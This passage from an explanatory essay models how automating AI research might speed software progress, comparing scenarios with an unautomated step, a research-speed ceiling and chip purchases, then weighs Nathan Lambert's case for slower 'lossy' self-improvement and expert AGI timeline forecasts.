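- **Progress stops at an unautomated step.** AI can improve only the parts of the software that use three quarters of the compute. Nobody improves the rest.

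Cunningham and colleagues call the third pattern a growth spurt. If the compute costs of two necessary parts add up, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A₁ is the efficiency of the part that AI does not improve and A₂ that of the part it does. In the invented laboratory, the unimproved part takes a quarter of the original compute, so efficiency can never rise more than fourfold.

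The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its level on the day of automation. All the numbers are illustrative, and the last row continues the old trend for comparison.

| Assumption | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour replaces compute freely | 2 | 11 | 590 | limit of software |
| Ceiling on research speed | 2 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Unautomated step | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
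| Old trend continues | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

In its first year, the laboratory makes about six years of its usual software progress if labour can freely replace compute, a little over two years with the ceiling, and 1.2 years with the unautomated step. But the first two cases are identical for the first two months, and even the growth spurt begins well above the old trend. So an early speed-up is weak evidence of how far the acceleration will go.

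The third case ends up below the old trend because nobody works on the step that AI cannot improve. In practice, the laboratory's staff would turn to that step, and progress would continue as fast as they could improve it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and less with new network architectures. A company could track these kinds of improvement separately to get early warning that a spurt was about to end.

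The results change again if the laboratory can buy more chips. If its computing power grew 3.3-fold in a year, the ceiling in the second case would rise from 5.7 to nearly 19 times the old speed, and the laboratory could also do larger training runs. Better AI helps pay for the chips, as the AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI.

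This adds another feedback loop to the one through research. In a version of Cunningham and colleagues' model that includes revenue, progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. They estimate the research loop's strength at 0.56, so the loops that run through spending on chips and data would have to add more than 0.44. A laboratory whose research loop is too weak to accelerate progress with a fixed supply of chips could then still accelerate, but only as fast as factories deliver new chips.

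### Reasons for expecting slower progress

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, accepts that AI will bring at least a year of rapid progress but doubts that progress will keep accelerating. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight because friction reduces the gain from each round of improvement.

Lambert's main reason is that agents are already good at lowering a single measure of error, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He thinks most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Research of this kind, which is the unautomated step in the invented laboratory, has no score that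 captures the whole goal, so more compute mainly allows more search for partial improvements.

Lambert also expects more agents to produce more repetition, which corresponds to a low return on parallel labour. He thinks AI gets harder to improve as it becomes more complex, and bases this on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who cited a decline in patents per person since the nineteenth century. Like Thorstad's examples, that decline does not rule out acceleration. The argument about evaluators is stronger, and the experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 on open research questions support it.

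Whether progress is "linear" also depends on how it is measured. In the AI Futures Project's model, the ECI currently rises by a steady 15 points a year while effective compute grows exponentially. Linear progress on that index would therefore continue the recent trend. That is compatible with very capable AI within a few years, but not with an intelligence explosion, in which the line would bend upwards.

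Many other experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on its panel put AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

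That definition makes data and feedback from the world more important than they are in forecasts about AI research. An AI could meet it only after learning management, law and teaching as well as programming. If skill at improving algorithms does little to speed up learning in other fields, one can expect AI research to be automated by 2030 and still accept a date in the 2040s for AGI as the institute defines it. The medians do not show how many of the experts reason this way. Some may expect every input to grow more slowly. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.
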